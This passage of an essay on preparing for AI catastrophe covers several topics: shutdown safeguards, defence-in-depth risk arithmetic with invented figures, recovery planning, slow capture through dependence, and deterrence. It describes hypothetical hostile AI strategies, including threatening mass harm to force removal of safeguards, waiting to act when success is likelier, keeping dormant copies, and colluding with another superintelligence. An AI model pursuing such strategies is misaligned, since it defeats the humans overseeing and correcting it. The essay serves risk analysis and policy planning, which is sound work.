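- Large power stations and grids keep a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass over a network, and restarting them requires two people to authenticate in person.

If both safeguards worked, an AI that had taken over every network still couldn't keep a robot workforce running or guarantee its own electricity. People would have something to bargain with, and possibly a way to win, although turning off the power would cause enormous harm.

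Such a list would probably be incomplete, and the AI would need to find only one omission. Yudkowsky, in his list for MIRI, compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why cold air came out, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know. Human attackers have also beaten some of the safeguards engineers would use. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. Gruetzemacher recognises part of this problem and warns policymakers against designing defences only for human attackers.

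Securing individual systems isn't enough to secure a society, because an AI that could kill millions of people, perhaps with weapons that governments had already built, could threaten to do so unless governments removed the other safeguards. The robot rule would also have to apply in every country that made robots in large numbers. Rebuilding that much infrastructure would take years, and AI might improve too quickly to allow that much time.

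*Option control* describes an even more pessimistic hypothesis, that only another superintelligence could stop a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage. If that is true, human safeguards could at best delay this. Yudkowsky doubts that a second superintelligence would help either, because the two might cooperate and exclude humans.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater's argument is good evidence against treating superintelligence as magic, but it does not show that any practical set of safeguards would be enough. It is most convincing for systems moderately more capable than people, which might have to take a risky route if engineers had closed the easy ones.

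### What the later layers are worth

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg distinguish three layers of defence against extinction in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from spreading to the whole world, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The chance of extinction is the chance that prevention fails, multiplied by the chance that response then fails, multiplied by the chance that resilience fails after both.

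The following figures are invented. The same calculation works for any unrecoverable failure.

| Case | Prevention fails | Response then fails | Resilience then fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Superintelligence that defeats both later layers | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |

In the first case, the later layers reduce the total risk by 99%. Halving the failure rate of any layer halves the total, so all three are worth working on. In the second case, the later layers reduce the total risk by only 2%. These layers can fail together, like the steps for shutting down a model, since an AI that could disable the emergency services could probably also disable the food reserves.

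Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the first serious failure involves a weaker system, against which response and resilience each fail only 10% of the time. The total is

0.01 × (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0069.

Without any planning, the total risk would be 0.01. Planning removes almost a third of that risk, even though it is nearly useless against a superintelligence. Almost all the benefit comes from the 30% figure, which nobody knows how to measure. If it were 80%, the total risk would be about 0.002.

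This calculation also shows where extra planning stops being useful. With the 30% figure, halving the response failure rate for weaker systems would reduce the total risk by only about 0.2%, because more than 99% of the remaining risk comes from the superintelligence. Halving the chance that prevention fails would still halve the total. Basic emergency plans are therefore well worth having, but perfecting them can't replace prevention.

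The result also assumes that people who survive the first failure are safe afterward. If half of the worlds that recovered later built a superintelligence and permanently lost control of it, the total risk would be about 0.0084. Planning would then remove only about 16% of the risk, and the rest of its apparent benefit would be a delay. Surviving a first emergency is much more valuable if people use the time to change how they build the next system.

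### What a recovery would preserve

Recovery from an AI emergency would have to repair damage from both the AI and the containment. Food and electricity would probably come first, because they determine how long containment can last. In the earlier example, responders took about 53 days to reduce 1,000 copies to one, even with containment. If containment included shutting down the networks that shops and lorries depend on, and a city had enough food for two weeks, officials would have to reconnect the networks long before the responders had finished.

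Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after global catastrophes, although no government has acted on their findings. Measures could include larger food stockpiles near cities and paper-based procedures for distributing them. Grid operators would need a tested way to restart the electricity network without their usual computers. Cold countries would also have to plan for heating, particularly for a loss of gas supply in winter.

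Institutions are harder to protect because they can appear to recover while people lose control of them. A government that took emergency powers to shut down data centres might keep those powers afterwards. Gruetzemacher argues that a recovery is inadequate if it restores infrastructure but concentrates power or closes off future choices. Courts, elections and independent news would therefore need to keep working without the affected systems, and emergency powers would need an end date. The American government has had continuity plans since the Cold War, but Gruetzemacher doubts they would work in a disaster on this scale.

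When a country is rushing to recover, the ability to change its decision later may be the easiest thing to give up. Suppose a company offers to restore the country's power grid in a week by putting its own AI in charge, while engineers would need two months to do it by hand. Accepting the offer could save many lives, but it could also leave the country unable to remove the new AI, which might have the same fault as the one that failed. A cautious government could accept the AI for a limited time but keep the engineers working on the manual system.

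Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take a similar view of the period before such an emergency. They argue that, whatever course AI development takes, the United States should prioritise avoiding strategic disaster and preserving its leaders' long-term options, rather than trying to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down. MIRI would object that avoiding disaster requires stopping the race, because a world that kept building more capable systems could eventually run out of options.

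Recovery planning matters only if some people survive and the AI can't prevent them from recovering. People in a remote shelter could survive an asteroid impact and rebuild, but a hostile superintelligence might search for survivors, so shelters and food stores would offer much less protection against it. However, Gruetzemacher notes that permanently losing control could leave people marginalised indefinitely rather than extinct. They would still need food, shelter and medicine, although providing these wouldn't restore human control.

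### Losing control through dependence

People could also lose control without an attack. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture" in which society comes to depend on AI in one sector after another, people forget how to do the work, and oversight weakens. After some years, officials might still have the legal power to switch the systems off but be unable to do so without causing a disaster.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't apply directly to this case. The AI doesn't need to foresee anything, hide its goals or disable anyone, and people have many chances to change course. Recovery is therefore much easier early on. It could still become impossible eventually, perhaps without anyone ever thinking to declare an emergency.

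Suppose an electricity company stops training people to run its grid by hand, and each year it loses 10% of those who still can. It needs half of the original number to supply power without AI. After six years 53% remain, and after seven, 48%. Nothing breaks in the seventh year, and the AI may be working better than ever, so no measurement of the AI's behaviour would reveal that the company had lost its backup. A recovery plan would need a trigger based on what people could still do, such as whether staff could run the grid by hand for a day.

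Gruetzemacher classes slow capture as accidental and generally recommends circuit breakers for accidents. Circuit breakers don't fit this case well, because disconnecting an AI that a country can't manage without would itself harm the country. Retraining staff and restoring older equipment could take longer than it took to become dependent on the AI. Governments would have to start this work while the AI still seemed to be working well, which is politically difficult because they would be paying for people and equipment that looked unnecessary.

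Dependence also makes a sudden failure more dangerous. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if misalignment or an ordinary malfunction triggered it. They argue that solving alignment would not remove the danger, because nobody can rule out malfunctions. They advise keeping a society in this state permanently prepared, with measures that include limits on AI's permissions, close monitoring and wide-reaching emergency plans. Relying on this is risky because the preparation has to work for as long as the vulnerability lasts.

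### Deterrence and false comfort

Resilience could deter a hostile AI before any emergency. Gruetzemacher argues that such an AI would be less confident of winning if society could survive drastic containment, and so might not try. The threat of containment has to be credible, so leaders must be willing to carry it out. The AI also has to know about the preparations, which means governments would have to reveal enough to discourage it without showing it how to get around them.

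The earlier example of an AI that can act now or wait a year shows how limited this effect could be. Resilience might cut the AI's current chance of success from 10% to 5%. It would then wait, because waiting still gives it a 9.5% chance, so the overall risk would hardly fall. People would also lose the warning that a failed attempt would have given them. Replacing the model more often, so that it had only a 5% chance of lasting the year, would not be enough alone, because the AI would still act immediately, with a 10% chance of success. Doing both would reduce the risk to 5%. Deterrence is therefore much more useful if developers can find or replace the model while it waits, and if its replacement doesn't have the same goals.

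Deterrence would have no effect on an AI that was already nearly certain to win, and little effect on one that lost nothing by failing. For example, an AI with dormant copies in many places might treat a failed attempt as a low-risk experiment.

The other side effect is false comfort. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), which calls for an immediate halt to frontier development, warns that people may respond to an AI disaster by investing in resilience instead of restricting AI. After a cyberattack on a power grid, for example, companies could offer AI to defend the grid, and the attack would become a reason to build more AI. Politicians might also prefer an emergency plan to restrictions on a profitable industry, because the plan would offend fewer people.

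The same essay contains some evidence against this worry. COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. They didn't invest much in resilience or prevention, so resilience can't have crowded out prevention. The bigger obstacle may be that people lose interest in both. Still, AI differs from pandemics because large companies would benefit from a claim that society was ready for the next model.

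In the invented figures, planning cut total risk from 0.01 to about 0.0069. If false comfort from the plan also led developers to raise the chance of a first failure from 1% to more than about 1.45%, the world would be less safe than without the plan. Faster development could do harm even if prevention failed no more often, because weaker systems would have less time to fail first. If their share of first failures fell from 30% to 10%, total risk would rise from about 0.0069 to about 0.0088.

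Regulators could reduce this danger by applying the nuclear rule that a good emergency plan doesn't excuse weak prevention. A developer would have to prepare for an escape, but couldn't use those preparations as evidence that a model capable of defeating them was safe to build.
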